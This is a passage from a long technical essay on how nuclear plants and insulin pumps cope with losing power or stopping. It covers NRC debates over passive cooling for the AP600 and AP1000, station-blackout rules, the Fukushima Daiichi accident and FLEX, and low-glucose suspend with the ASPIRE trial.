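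The NRC staff refused to give credit for the plan. Diesel fuel was the only off-site supply that an existing plant's safety case could count on, and plants typically had to hold enough for seven days. Portable pumps in a supplier's yard were outside the plant owner's control, so nobody could be sure they would work, and a storm or earthquake might damage them. The disaster that cut the power might also block the roads, and a radiation release could prevent deliveries. The staff also thought it wrong to make local communities responsible for a nuclear plant's safety while they were dealing with a disaster of their own.

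Their evidence was Hurricane Andrew, which hit the Turkey Point nuclear plant in Florida on 24 August 1992. (Taylor's paper gives the year as 1993.) The site had no reliable grid power for six and a half days and ran its emergency diesels the whole time. The storm blocked every road to the site, and fuel trucks could not get in for two days.

Turkey Point doesn't quite prove the staff's case, because the trucks arrived after two days and an AP600 would not have needed help until the end of the third. But that is a margin of only one day, from a single storm. Pumps and generators are also harder to get after a hurricane than fuel, because hospitals and waterworks will want them too. In terms of the response-time sum, the staff objected that the event that creates the need for help also lengthens the mobilisation time, t₃.

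They recommended that the site be able to handle every design-basis event with its own equipment and supplies "for the long term". After seven days, the owner could count on deliveries of consumables such as fuel. The equipment didn't have to start automatically, but it had to be ready to connect and protected from natural disasters. The commissioners approved this on 15 January 1997 (Hoyle, 1997, *Staff Requirements*). The seven-day period matched the fuel stocks at existing plants and was half a day longer than Turkey Point would have needed.

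Some confusion followed about how strong the new equipment had to be. Callan (1997), in *Implementation of Staff Position in SECY-96-128*, explained that it need not meet the full standard for safety equipment. It had to be designed for the same earthquake as safety equipment, but its working machines did not need shake tests to prove that they would still run. It also needed protection from floods and from a Category 5 hurricane, for which Callan accepted a design wind speed of 200 miles per hour, compared with 300 for the AP600's main safety equipment.

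Callan considered this reasonable because the record showed only two Category 5 hurricanes that century, not including Andrew. Meteorologists reclassified Andrew as a Category 5 storm in 2002, so the stricter choice turned out to be right, though it was based on an incomplete record.

The equipment Callan listed for the AP600 is modest: two generators of about 15 kilowatts, two pumps that each move about 100 gallons a minute, four fans and a tank of roughly 350,000 gallons. Each pump delivers about 6 kilograms of water a second. Even the larger AP1000 would need only a little over 4 kilograms a second at hour 72 if all the water evaporated.

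The AP1000's second tank, at ground level, holds 780,000 gallons of water, or about 2,950 tonnes, according to the NRC. By the same calculation, cooling the containment from the end of day three to the end of day seven would take about 1,300 tonnes. The tank must also top up the used-fuel pool, and some water will again run off without evaporating, but the tank holds enough for both.

Under Westinghouse's original plan, S₁, the time at which the first support starts working, depended on roads and suppliers. Under the seven-day rule, it depends on people who are already on site and have three days to connect a pump. Roads now matter only for the second handover, when the decay heat is about a quarter lower and only a few items need to be delivered.

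The NRC requires the owner of an AP1000 to control how long this equipment is out of service, but does not require the plant to shut down if the owner misses the repair deadline. A reactor could therefore keep running for some time with its second stage of support unavailable. The NRC thought this acceptable because the equipment did not meet its criteria for stricter limits.

### Weak forces and sticking valves

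Passive cooling avoids the most obvious failure, a pump losing power, but the forces that replace the pump are small. A column of water ten metres high exerts about one atmosphere of pressure at its base. Natural circulation depends only on the difference in weight between hot and cold water, which might produce a fifth of an atmosphere over the same height. A stiff valve or a pocket of gas that a pump could easily overcome would slow or stop such a weak flow.

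In the 1990s NRC staff were particularly worried that a check valve might stick when only a small pressure difference was pushing it open, and were unsure how steam and water would flow through the depressurisation valves. According to the NRC, Westinghouse responded by fitting the core makeup tanks with valves that are normally open. It also arranged other injection lines so that the pressure difference across their check valves stays small during normal operation.

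Westinghouse then ran test programmes, and the NRC tested and analysed the whole system itself over a wide range of conditions. The NRC concluded that this work had "reduced, but not eliminated" the uncertainty about how heat and water would behave. Taylor had also questioned whether the planned start-up tests could put the passive systems through conditions like those of a real accident. A utility can't boil the containment's water tank every month to check that the steam returns as water, whereas it can start a standby pump that often.

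The IAEA is still working on how to judge new technology of this kind. Its draft guide, *Safety Demonstration of Innovative Technology in Nuclear Power Plants*, lists a lack of operating experience and poorly validated computer codes among the reasons a design may be hard to prove safe. The first four AP1000s entered commercial operation only in 2018 and early 2019, so there is not much operating experience yet.

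For the AP600, Westinghouse proposed to show that the reactor had large safety margins even under pessimistic assumptions, instead of assigning a probability to each uncertainty. The NRC staff agreed in principle. The NRC's independent advisory committee accepted that this might be expedient but wanted work on the probabilities to continue. This was reasonable, because a large margin helps only against the kinds of error that the analysts considered.

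Since some doubt remained, the NRC decided to oversee the ordinary powered systems that back up the passive ones. These include pumps that can cool the reactor during a shutdown and the diesel generators that power them. In most incidents the operators would use this equipment first, and the passive systems would start only if it failed. To find out which backups mattered, Westinghouse repeated its risk calculation assuming they all failed.

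The AP1000's calculated frequency of a large radioactive release was above the NRC's goal of one in a million per reactor-year when analysts counted only the passive systems. The reactor met the goal once they also counted a separate set of manual controls, which operators can use to start the passive systems when the automatic signals fail. The NRC therefore put those controls under the plant's formal operating limits.

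The claim of 72 hours without an operator covers design-basis events with the single most limiting equipment failure. The risk calculation also includes rare combinations of several failures, so the two do not contradict each other. If enough automatic equipment fails at the start, a person may have to act well before hour 72.

Regulators also approved an extra system for accidents in which the core melts. The AP600 relied on natural settling to remove radioactive particles from the air in the containment, whereas existing plants can use water sprays. NRC staff thought the science too uncertain to rely on settling alone. In January 1997 the commissioners declined the staff's proposal for additional equipment as presented, partly because it seemed inconsistent with a passive plant. By the end of June they had approved a containment spray or an equivalent because it was uncertain how passive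 systems would perform, according to a second *Staff Requirements* memo by Hoyle (1997).

On 15 December 1999, the commissioners approved the rule certifying the AP600 (Vietti-Cook 1999, *Staff Requirements*), but nobody built one. The AP1000, which Westinghouse submitted for certification in 2002, kept the AP600's passive systems and the arrangements for overseeing their backups.

### Putting a number on "indefinitely"

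The original claim for one part of the AP1000 went far beyond 72 hours. According to the design document published by the NRC, the heat exchanger and the containment cooling together could remove decay heat "for an indefinite time", assuming that steam from the tank condenses on the steel wall and returns through the gutter.

Small losses from that cycle add up. By the formula above, decay heat boils about 1,500 tonnes of water out of the inner tank between hour 5 and hour 72. If one-tenth of the condensed steam dripped off or ran past the gutter, the tank would lose 150 tonnes by the end of the third day and about another 40 on the fourth. The level would eventually fall and uncover the heat exchanger's tubes, even with plenty of water still on the roof.

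The accident analyses could not have revealed this. The analysts assumed that the exchanger would work indefinitely, so they could stop each calculation as soon as the plant met the acceptance criteria. NRC staff later questioned the assumption. Taylor had already reported in 1996 that Westinghouse had agreed to address the uncertainties in the AP600's long-term cooling but that the staff had received nothing on them.

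In 2013 and 2014 Duke Energy Florida, a utility that planned but never built two AP1000s at its Levy site, submitted changes to improve the return of water to the tank, according to the NRC. The NRC's list of departures from the certified design includes added downspouts on the inside of the containment and "quantification of the term 'indefinitely'".

The two AP1000s then under construction at Vogtle in Georgia needed a similar change. NRC's *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc., Vogtle Electric Generating Plant* (2017) reports that the agency approved it on 27 February 2017. The change was meant to return condensed water more efficiently and so support long-term cooling.

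In a version of its blackout timeline with a 2021 copyright date, Westinghouse still describes the cooling cycle as continuing "indefinitely". The word is harmless in a brochure, but people had been able to stop calculating when it was used in a safety analysis.

Vogtle's two units are still the only AP1000s running in the United States (Dalton 2026, *US NRC Approves Exemption Request For Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification*). In July 2026 the NRC exempted Westinghouse from the rules on when it could apply to renew the design's certification. Westinghouse wants the renewed version to reflect experience from Vogtle.

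### A week or more, in hotter air

GE Vernova's *ESBWR passive safety*, a fact sheet from July 2025, claims that the ESBWR can be cooled for more than seven days without alternating-current power or human action. The ESBWR is a large boiling-water reactor that the NRC certified in 2014 but nobody has built yet. Steam from the reactor rises to heat exchangers in pools of water above it, condenses and runs back down. This system still works if battery power is lost, but other passive systems on the ESBWR, including the one that refills the reactor after a pipe break, need battery power to start.

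Because decay heat keeps falling, seven days of it contain only about 1.8 times as much energy as the first three. For the ESBWR's 4,500 MW of thermal power, the Way–Wigner formula gives 9.4 terajoules in a week, enough to boil away about 3,800 tonnes of water. After that, operators can refill the pools through connections outside the reactor building, using an installed diesel pump, a fire truck or a hand-carried pump. A small low-pressure pump is much easier to find in an emergency than a large generator, so the design shortens the response time as well as lengthening the grace period. These are the manufacturer's own claims.

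NuScale advertises that its small reactors can go without an operator indefinitely. The reactor modules sit in a shared pool of water that warms and then boils away, leaving them to cool in air. By then, the decay heat should be low enough for air to carry away. "Indefinitely" has a physical basis here that it lacked for the AP1000's gutter, because air cooling uses no stored water, though it still depends on the air temperature.

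Frantzis, Faraji Najarkolaie and colleagues presented a paper on that dependence, *Challenges in Evaluating Passive Safety System Performance for Nuclear Power Technologies*, at a risk-assessment conference in July 2026. Passive systems release their heat to the surrounding air or water, and because the driving forces are weak, a change in the surroundings affects them more than it affects a pump. Risk assessments nevertheless usually assume that future weather will be like past weather. Analyses of one type of gas-cooled reactor, for example, commonly assume that the outside air never gets hotter than about 40°C.

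The evidence that Frantzis and colleagues review is mostly reassuring about safety. In simulations, NuScale's design kept enough safety margin during a long blackout even when the emergency core cooling also failed. Another team found that plausible changes in the weather measurably shifted the chance that cooling of the AP1000's containment would fall short. Frantzis and colleagues conclude that safety margins broadly survive moderate changes, and that the larger effect will be on how often plants have to cut power or shut down. They ran no new simulations, so their conclusion covers only the conditions that earlier analysts chose to test.

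The effect on the AP1000 is moderate, probably because most of the cooling comes from evaporation, and water that starts at 40°C instead of 20°C absorbs only about 3% less heat before it evaporates. Warmer air also weakens the draught past the steel, which is harder to estimate by hand. The roof tank should have enough spare water to make up for a loss of a few per cent.

The response time may be the more vulnerable side of the inequality. Frantzis and colleagues point out that heatwaves, droughts and hurricanes are regional and can affect several plants at once. Hurricane Irma forced unplanned outages at two Florida plants in 2017, including Turkey Point. They are concerned with electricity supply, but the same storm would also leave several sites waiting for the same fuel trucks to get through the same blocked roads. A plant with seven days of supplies can withstand that delay longer than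 one with three, if its owner has kept the tanks full and the pumps working.

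## Station blackout, Fukushima and staged support for reactors, 1988 to 2026

Most reactors in service cool themselves with pumps that run on alternating current (AC) from the grid or the plant's diesel generators. Engineers call the loss of both sources a *station blackout*. The plant still has batteries for its instruments and valves, and often a pump that runs on the reactor's steam. The plant's *coping time* is how long it can keep the core cooled and the containment intact with what remains.

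### How the 1988 rule sets a coping time

Utilities had reported many diesel generators that failed to start or keep running, according to NRC's *Item A-44*, a history of the problem. In June 1988 the NRC responded with a rule, *§ 50.63 Loss of all alternating current power* (eCFR), which requires each water-cooled plant to withstand a blackout "for a specified duration" and recover from it. The owner must justify the duration using four factors: the number of spare generators, their reliability, how often the plant is likely to lose the grid, and how long the grid will probably take to come back.

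A short formula shows how the factors fit together. If λ is the number of grid losses a year, q the chance that every generator fails, R the time needed to restore power and C the coping time, then the yearly frequency of blackouts that outlast the plant is

F = λ × q × P(R > C)

An owner who wants a low F can improve any of the three terms. A longer coping time reduces only the last one.

Owners don't have to work this out from scratch. NRC's *Station Blackout* (1988), usually known as Regulatory Guide 1.155, reduces the method to a set of tables that give between 2 and 16 hours. Take an invented plant on a hurricane coast. It has two diesel generators, either of which is enough to remove the decay heat, and shares neither with another reactor. All its power lines arrive along one corridor, and salt spray could short-circuit its switchyard. The guide estimates how often severe weather will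 cut the grid connection with

f = 0.00013h₁ + bh₂ + 0.012h₃ + ch₄

Here h₁ is the yearly snowfall in inches, h₂ the yearly number of strong tornadoes per square mile, h₃ the yearly number of storms with winds of 75 to 124 miles per hour, and h₄ the yearly number of hurricanes. The factor b is 72.3 if the lines share a single corridor and 12.5 if they spread out in different directions. The factor c is 0.78 for a switchyard vulnerable to salt and zero otherwise.

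Suppose the site gets 20 inches of snow a year, 0.0001 tornadoes per square mile, 0.2 storms and 0.05 hurricanes. Then

f = 0.0026 + 0.0072 + 0.0024 + 0.0390 ≈ 0.051

or about one loss of the grid every 20 years, mostly because of salt. If the plant also has no way to restore outside power within two hours of a storm, it falls into the worst of the guide's three groups for grid supply. The required coping time then depends on the generators.

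| Invented plant | Generators start 97.5% of the time | Generators start 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| With a way to restore outside power within 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| With a third generator instead | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| With both | 4 hours | 4 hours |

Two generators that each fail one time in 20 will both fail one time in 400, if the failures are independent. For this plant, that means a blackout from severe weather about once in 8,000 years. To keep F below an illustrative ceiling of one in 100,000 years, power would have to return within the coping time in 92% of blackouts. With the better generators, 69% would be enough.

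With three generators that are each 95% reliable, F would be below the ceiling even with no coping time, but the guide still requires 8 hours. Generators on the same site rely on the same fuel suppliers and mechanics and can be hit by the same flood, so their failures are not fully independent. The guide identifies these common causes of failure as a weakness of AC power supplies.

The reliability figure strongly affects the coping time, but the test for it is lenient. An owner may claim 97.5% if the plant's generators, on average, started in more than 90% of their last 20 demands. Two other tests are stricter and use longer records, but the owner has to pass only one of the three. A plant with two generators that actually fail one time in 20 has about an 86% chance of passing the easiest test, and could then halve its coping time from 16 hours to 8. The owner must afterwards use 97.5% as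 the target in its maintenance programme, which should eventually reveal that the claim was too high.

The owner then has to show that the plant can last that long in a blackout that begins after at least 100 days at full power, by checking its battery capacity, cooling water and compressed air. Under the guide, the owner can assume that operators act in time, for example by switching off equipment that doesn't need battery power. A plant with a coping time of 8 hours may therefore have a much shorter grace period, in the strict sense of time without human action.

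A plant that can start a separate power source within 10 minutes doesn't have to do the analysis. This is sensible if the source works, but if it fails too, the plant has no demonstrated coping time. The NRC noted in 2013 that the rule also assumed only one reactor would lose power at a site with several.

### Fukushima Daiichi, 11 to 14 March 2011

Japan's guidelines were less strict. In practice, designers did not have to plan for a blackout longer than about 30 minutes, because the authorities expected the power lines or generators to be repaired quickly. The fullest official account of the Fukushima accident comes from a government-appointed committee led by Yotaro Hatamura, an engineer who studies failures. The committee reported in December 2011 and July 2012.

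The earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. Units 1, 2 and 3 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically, the grid connection failed and the diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the buildings, and by 15:41 none of the three reactors had AC power. At Units 1 and 2 the water also disabled the batteries or the panels that distributed their power. Unit 3's batteries stood slightly higher and survived.

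| Reactor | Cooling available without AC power | Designed to last | Lasted after the blackout began | Then without water for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | Two isolation condensers | About 8 hours | Almost no time | About 14 hours, counted from the blackout |
| Unit 2 | One steam-driven pump | About 8 hours, limited by batteries | About 70 hours | About 6½ hours |
| Unit 3 | Two steam-driven pumps, one after the other | About 8 hours, limited by batteries | Up to 35 hours | Nearly 7 hours |

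All three cores melted. The cooling on Units 2 and 3 lasted several times longer than it was designed to, so the length of the first stage can't fully explain the meltdowns.

### Unit 1: when closing a valve is both safe and unsafe

An *isolation condenser* is a passive cooler much like the AP1000's heat exchanger. Steam rises from the reactor into tubes inside a tank of water, condenses and runs back down by gravity, so the condenser needs no pump. Unit 1 had two, with their tanks outside the containment.

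Each loop ran through four valves, two inside the containment and two outside. Three normally stood open, and opening the fourth started the cooling. A broken pipe in the loop would have let radioactive steam out of the reactor, so a detection circuit monitored the flow and closed all four valves if it found signs of a break. The designers made the circuit respond the same way if it lost its own power and could no longer detect a break.

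The choice is fail-safe for isolation, because a loss of power cannot leave a broken pipe open, but the same loss can shut off cooling. When the flood cut the circuit's battery supply, the circuit sent the signal to close. The valves needed power for their electric motors, which still had it for a short time because the supplies failed at slightly different moments. The valves inside the containment closed at least part of the way, but nobody has established exactly how far.

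The operators had also shut the fourth valve themselves a few minutes before the wave arrived. The condensers had been cooling the reactor faster than its limit of 55°C an hour, and opening and closing that valve was the normal way to control the rate. Without the tsunami they would have reopened it. When some battery power returned at about 18:18, they opened the two outer valves of one loop. They saw a little steam but soon closed the loop, fearing that its tank had run dry. They could not reach the inner valves, which needed AC power and were inside the containment. Seven months later the tank was still about 65% full, compared with a usual 80%, so the loop had removed very little heat.

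Managers at the site believed the condensers were working until shortly before midnight, when they found that the pressure in the containment was far too high. They took eight hours to notice the failure (t₁ in the response-time sum), about as long as the condensers could have run. The Hatamura committee found that none of the operators on duty had ever run an isolation condenser before that day.

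One way to analyse the designers' choice is to compare the harm on each side. Closing the valves on a lost signal is right if

P(break | signal lost) × harm from a leak > P(cooling needed | signal lost) × harm from no cooling

If a single fuse blows in an otherwise healthy plant, other systems can cool the core, so the right-hand side is small and closing the valves is reasonable. In a station blackout, cooling is certainly needed and a broken pipe is still unlikely, so the valves should stay open, but the circuit could not distinguish a blackout from a blown fuse.

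Regulators had also considered only the need to close valves. The 1988 American guide requires plants to be able to close their containment valves in a blackout, and exempts valves that "fail closed on a loss of power" because these need no attention. The exemption is correct for preventing leaks, but it does not help when someone needs a valve to be open.

Later designs mostly avoid the conflict through their layout. The AP1000's heat exchanger is inside the containment, so steam from a broken tube or pipe would stay inside too. Its valves can therefore safely move to the cooling position when they lose their air supply. Where a pipe has to leave the containment, the designer still has to choose which function the valve protects when it fails, and the term "fail-safe" alone doesn't identify that function.

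### Units 2 and 3: extra time and failed hand-overs

Steam from Unit 2's reactor drove a turbine pump that sent water back into the reactor and needed batteries only for control. Operators restarted it at 15:39, two minutes before the power failed. If they had been three minutes slower, Unit 2 would probably have had no cooling that night either.

Without control power, the valve that regulates steam to the turbine opened fully. The pump should then have overfilled the reactor and destroyed itself. The most widely accepted explanation is that the reactor did overfill, and water spilled into the steam line. The mixture of water and steam drove the turbine less strongly, so the pump slowed and the water level fell until drier steam sped it up again. Operators could not confirm that the pump was running until about three o'clock the next morning. The system regulated itself by accident for nearly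 three days.

Those 70 hours were not part of a grace period, because nobody could have counted on them beforehand, but the crews tried hard to use them. Workers ran a heavy cable from a generator truck to Unit 2's switchboard and had just connected it when Unit 1's reactor building exploded on the afternoon of 12 March and damaged the cable. Others set up fire engines and hoses to pump in seawater, but the explosion at Unit 3 on the morning of 14 March wrecked them.

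The steam-driven pump stopped around midday on 14 March. By the evening the crew had new hoses and had lowered the reactor's pressure enough for a fire engine to pump water in, but then found that the fire engine had run out of fuel. Seawater started to flow just before 8 p.m. Each stage of support had depended on the neighbouring reactors staying intact, but planners had not accounted for this because they assumed a blackout at only one unit.

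At Unit 3 the hand-over failed for a different reason. Its first pump ran until late morning on 12 March, and a larger one started automatically an hour later. Early on 13 March the operators shut down the larger pump because it was running below its design pressure and they feared it would break and leak steam. They planned to switch to a fire pump, which could work only at low pressure, but the batteries were by then too weak to open the valves that would have let the pressure out. The reactor's pressure climbed, the operators could not restart the larger pump, and they eventually opened the valves with batteries taken from cars.

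The Hatamura committee criticised the operators for stopping one source of water before they had confirmed the next. In terms of the staged-support condition, they ended stage one themselves without checking that stage two had begun. The criticism may be slightly harsh, because later analysis by TEPCO, the plant's owner, suggests that the larger pump had stopped delivering much water some hours before the operators switched it off.

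The Fukushima Daini plant, about 12 kilometres to the south, shows what a successful hand-over required. The same tsunami knocked out most of its cooling, but one power line survived, giving the staff lights, instruments and something to connect new cable to. Workers laid about nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand, mostly in little more than a day, and replaced flooded motors. All four reactors were safely shut down by 15 March.

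### From 8 and 72 hours to three phases

In July 2011 an NRC task force proposed a new blackout rule. Every plant would have to cope for 8 hours with installed equipment, and then for up to 72 hours with further equipment, procedures and training. Owners would also have to arrange in advance for outside supplies that could arrive within the 72 hours even if a disaster had damaged the roads. This is the staged-support condition with E₀ = 8 hours and E₁ = 72 hours.

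The NRC issued an order, which was faster than making a new rule but did not include those numbers. The order, dated 12 March 2012, required plants to prepare in three phases, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. In the first, the plant relies on installed equipment. In the second, staff bring out portable equipment kept on site. In the third, outside resources keep the plant cool indefinitely. The industry calls its version of the plan FLEX, and each plant works out its own hours.

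Eight days later, NRC's *Station Blackout* (2012) began work on changing the 1988 rule. That work ended in a separate rule, NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (August 2019), which turned the orders into a general requirement, section 50.155. The blackout rule kept its original four factors, and neither 8 nor 72 hours became the legal minimum for ordinary plants.

For the third phase, the industry built two depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, now called the National SAFER Response Centers and known in early plans as regional response centres. Each holds five sets of pumps, generators and hoses, four of which are ready to leave at any time. The centres have committed to deliver equipment to any US plant within 24 hours of a request, using helicopters for the last stretch if the roads are blocked.

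The 24 hours cover only part of the response time. They run from the request for help to the arrival of equipment at a delivery point, so they exclude the time spent noticing and diagnosing the problem beforehand and connecting the equipment afterwards. In an invented example, a plant's batteries last 12 hours if operators switch off enough equipment. The staff need 9 hours to set up a portable generator, which has fuel on site until hour 72. They call a centre at hour 4, the delivery arrives at hour 28, and they have it working at hour 40. The margin is 3 hours when the generator takes over from the batteries and 32 hours when the delivered equipment takes over from the generator.

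If the disaster makes every delay 50% longer, the off-site equipment is working at hour 60, which is still soon enough, but the portable generator is not ready until hour 13½, after the batteries have died. The weak point in a plan like this one is the first night, when the people already on shift have to drag cables through any debris in the yard. Most worry about staged support, however, concerns roads and helicopters. Industry guidance assumes that nobody else can reach the site for the first six hours and that access stays limited until hour 24.

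### What drills and real outages have tested

No US plant has yet gone through all three phases, so the evidence comes from separate rehearsals and inspections. The response centres rehearsed deliveries to two plants in 2014 while NRC staff watched, and the NRC inspected the arrangements at every site. These checks showed that the equipment existed and fitted the connections, and that trucks could bring more. They could not show how a tired shift would carry out the whole response in the dark after an earthquake.

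Portable generators and pumps have tended to fail more often in tests than the permanent machines they stand in for, as might be expected of equipment that is usually in storage. Owners therefore keep at least one spare set on site. A spare helps if a generator won't start, but not if a flood reaches the building where both are stored.

In August 2020, a windstorm cut every outside power line to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa and damaged its cooling towers. The diesel generators started and ran until power returned the next day, although debris began to clog a strainer in the water supply that cooled one of them. The portable equipment stayed in reserve, so the storm tested only the assumption that the permanent generators are independent of the weather, and that assumption came fairly close to failing.

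The longest test of grid recovery was at the Zaporizhzhia plant in wartime Ukraine, which lost all outside power on 23 September 2025 and got it back a month later, after a local ceasefire let crews repair the lines. Its six reactors had been shut down for a long time, so they needed little cooling, and diesel generators powered that cooling throughout. The 30-day outage was 45 times as long as the longest coping time in the American guide's tables. It did no harm because the generators worked and fuel kept arriving, and both depended on people being able to reach the site.

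The NRC had intended to require drills. JURIST, a legal news service, published a copy of the 2015 draft rule that lists a paragraph on drills and exercises. The text in force, in eCFR's *§ 50.155 Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, requires training but has no such paragraph. Owners may still hold drills, and many do. Training alone can teach each person a task without revealing that two tasks need the same forklift at the same time.

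### One disaster can delay every phase

The usual objection to staged support is that the stages are not independent. A flood deep enough to disable the permanent generators may also reach the portable ones, close the road to the delivery point and keep the next shift from reaching the plant. Fukushima is the obvious evidence, and NRC staff made the same argument about roads after Hurricane Andrew, long before anyone proposed FLEX.

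FLEX partly addresses this. Owners can keep portable equipment in a strong building or split it between separate places on the site. The order of March 2012 corrected the old assumption that only one reactor on a site would lose power, by requiring strategies that work for every reactor at once. Section 50.155 kept that requirement. The two response centres are far enough apart that a single disaster is very unlikely to hit both. However, the Memphis centre is close to the New Madrid fault zone, so a large earthquake there could damage it along with some of the plants it would supply, and the Phoenix centre would have to supply them instead.

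A larger gap remains in how well owners must protect the portable equipment. Under section 50.155 it must survive natural events as severe as those in the plant's original design basis, but it is meant for use in worse ones. After Fukushima the NRC made every owner recalculate the local earthquake and flood hazards, and many of the new figures were higher. The 2015 draft would have required protection against the recalculated hazards.

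In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to drop that requirement along with the one on drills. The majority preferred to deal with the higher hazards plant by plant, under powers the NRC already had. Jeff Baran, who voted against the change, argued that it left the rule without its main lesson from Fukushima. His objection seems logically right, because a flood above the design basis is one of the most likely reasons for needing the pumps. The practical effect depends on the site. A plant on high ground loses little, and many owners had already protected their equipment to the higher level while the draft was pending.

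### What regulators require in 2026

An American plant in 2026 therefore has to meet two rules. The 1988 rule still requires it to withstand a blackout for a duration based on the four factors. The method has not changed, and in June 2026 the NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* found no technical or regulatory problems with the 1988 guide. The second rule, Section 50.155, requires the plant to maintain or restore cooling after a worse event and to obtain outside help "indefinitely", or until the site can manage without it. It sets no hours for any phase. An owner may change the arrangements without the NRC's approval after demonstrating that they still comply.

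A presidential order of May 2025 told the NRC to revise nearly all its rules, and on 16 July 2026 the agency proposed changes to much of reactor licensing in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The proposal would define design-basis and rarer events by how often they are likely to begin. According to the NRC's slides for a public meeting, *Executive Order 14300* (2026), owners could use more realistic assumptions for the rarer events and could leave the rarest out of the analysis. They would still have to analyse events that a regulation already requires them to analyse, so blackouts should remain in the analysis.

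Owners could also propose their own acceptance criteria to replace existing ones if they show the same level of safety. According to the slides, this option applies to all the regulations in the part that contains both blackout rules, so an owner could presumably use it to argue for a different coping time. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because the 1988 guide already allows other durations with a justification.

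A second proposal followed in September. Hale's summary (2026) in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* mentions no change to the rules on blackouts or portable equipment, but describes a more graded approach to earthquake design. Section 50.155 ties the protection of portable equipment to the design basis, so a new plant designed for a smaller earthquake could also store its emergency pumps in a weaker building. Neither proposal is final. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists expected dates of 26 February 2027 for the first and 31 March for the second.

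Japan, by contrast, specified the hours in the requirements its new regulator adopted in 2013. Batteries must last 24 hours, with nothing switched off for the first 8. The site must be able to deal with an accident for seven days using what it already has. The owner must have arranged for outside support to arrive within six days, which leaves a one-day margin that an inspector can check.

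## Insulin pumps that suspend for two hours, 2009 to 2026

An insulin pump can stop at once when its user's blood glucose falls too low. How long it can stay off depends mainly on the user, who will become seriously ill if the insulin does not resume. The pump itself sets very little limit, because stopping uses up no water or fuel.

### Too much insulin and too little

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lets the body take glucose out of the blood. A pump replaces the missing insulin by delivering a steady *basal* flow under the skin all day, and the user adds larger doses at meals.

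Too much insulin causes *hypoglycaemia*, or low glucose, which deprives the brain of fuel. A severe low can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death, according to *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* (Elleri, Dunger and Hovorka, 2011). Most severe lows happen during sleep, between midnight and 8 a.m., when the body's defences against them are weak.

With too little insulin, blood glucose rises and the body burns fat instead of glucose, which releases acids called *ketones*. High levels of ketones cause *diabetic ketoacidosis*, which can also be fatal. Pumps hold only fast-acting insulin, so a user whose pump stops has no long-acting insulin as a backup.

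A pump therefore can't safely stay on or off for long. Unlike the valves on Fukushima's isolation condensers, though, it can alternate, staying off while glucose recovers and restarting before ketones build up.

### What happens when nobody answers the alarm

Medtronic, a US device maker, introduced *low-glucose suspend* on its Paradigm Veo pump, which went on sale outside the United States in 2009. The American version, the MiniMed 530G, followed in September 2013. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes how the feature works in its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2015).

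A sensor under the skin sends the pump a glucose reading every five minutes. The pump compares it with a threshold the user set between 60 and 90 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), or 3.3 to 5.0 millimoles per litre. If the reading is at or below the threshold, the pump sounds an alarm and a siren, and what happens next depends on the user.

| User's response | What the pump does | When it can next suspend automatically |
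|---|---|---|
| None | Stops insulin for two hours, then resumes | Four hours after resuming |
| Accepts the suspension | Stops insulin for two hours, then resumes | As little as 5 minutes after resuming |
| Cancels the suspension | Continues basal insulin | After 5 to 60 minutes, depending on a setting |

The user can restart the insulin at any time during the two hours. If nobody responds, the pump resumes after two hours and won't suspend again for four hours, even if glucose is still below the threshold, so it can be off for at most two hours in every six. But a user who keeps accepting the alarm can have almost no basal insulin for as long as the readings stay low.

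The difference makes sense if a response shows that somebody is awake, and if that person then checks the reading with a finger-prick blood test. The FDA warned that repeated suspensions, especially after a false first reading, raise the risk of ketosis and possibly ketoacidosis.

The pump restarts by itself, whereas the European rule for spacecraft leaves recovery from safe mode to ground controllers. A spacecraft can wait for them, but an unconscious person can't restart a pump and would eventually be harmed if it stayed off. The phrase "up to two hours" is correct for the pump, though it was wrong for the AP1000, because two hours is the longest the pump will stay off by itself. Nobody has guaranteed that the user will be safe for that long.

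A pump needs computation to restart insulin delivery, but not to keep it suspended. If the pump's electronics fail during a suspension, delivery may never resume.

### Why two hours

The pump has to stop for long enough to affect blood glucose, because insulin already under the skin keeps entering the blood after the pump stops. Elleri and colleagues report an absorption delay of 30 to 100 minutes, so a 20-minute stop would do little for a sleeper whose glucose was falling fast. They also report that seizures may follow when sensor readings stay low for two to four hours, so the pump has to act well before then.

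Ketone buildup limits how long a pump can safely suspend insulin. In experiments, people with type 1 diabetes have gone several hours without pump insulin before developing substantial ketosis. A suspension of more than two hours would therefore be safe for someone who starts with low glucose and a working sensor. But the sensor may report low glucose falsely, and a user whose glucose was already high when the pump stopped has less time. Doctors' main worry about the first suspending pumps was high glucose after a false alarm.

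A simple formula describes the choice. Let p be the chance that the low reading is right and τ the longest suspension allowed. Then the expected harm is

H(τ) = p × L(τ) + (1 − p) × K(τ)

L is the remaining expected harm if the low is real, and it falls over the first few hours as τ grows. K is the harm from stopping insulin that the user needed, and it rises with τ. A more accurate sensor raises p and justifies a longer stop. The choice of two hours doesn't follow from the facts above, and 90 minutes or three hours might also have been defensible. Researchers used a 90-minute stop in laboratory tests of a pump that acted on predicted lows.

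### The ASPIRE trial

The best evidence on the two-hour limit comes from the ASPIRE In-Home trial, reported in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (2013). Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues randomly assigned 247 people aged 16 to 70 to a pump with or without automatic suspension. Both groups wore glucose sensors for three months. To qualify, people needed to have at least two night-time lows, each lasting more than 20 minutes, during a two-week trial run.

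| Result over three months | With suspension (121 people) | Without suspension (126 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Night-time lows per person per week | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Night-time sensor readings below 70 mg/dL | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Night-time sensor readings below 50 mg/dL | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| Severe lows (coma, seizure or medical help) | 0 | 4 |
| Ketoacidosis | 0 | 0 |
| Average blood ketones, mmol per litre | 0.31 | 0.28 |

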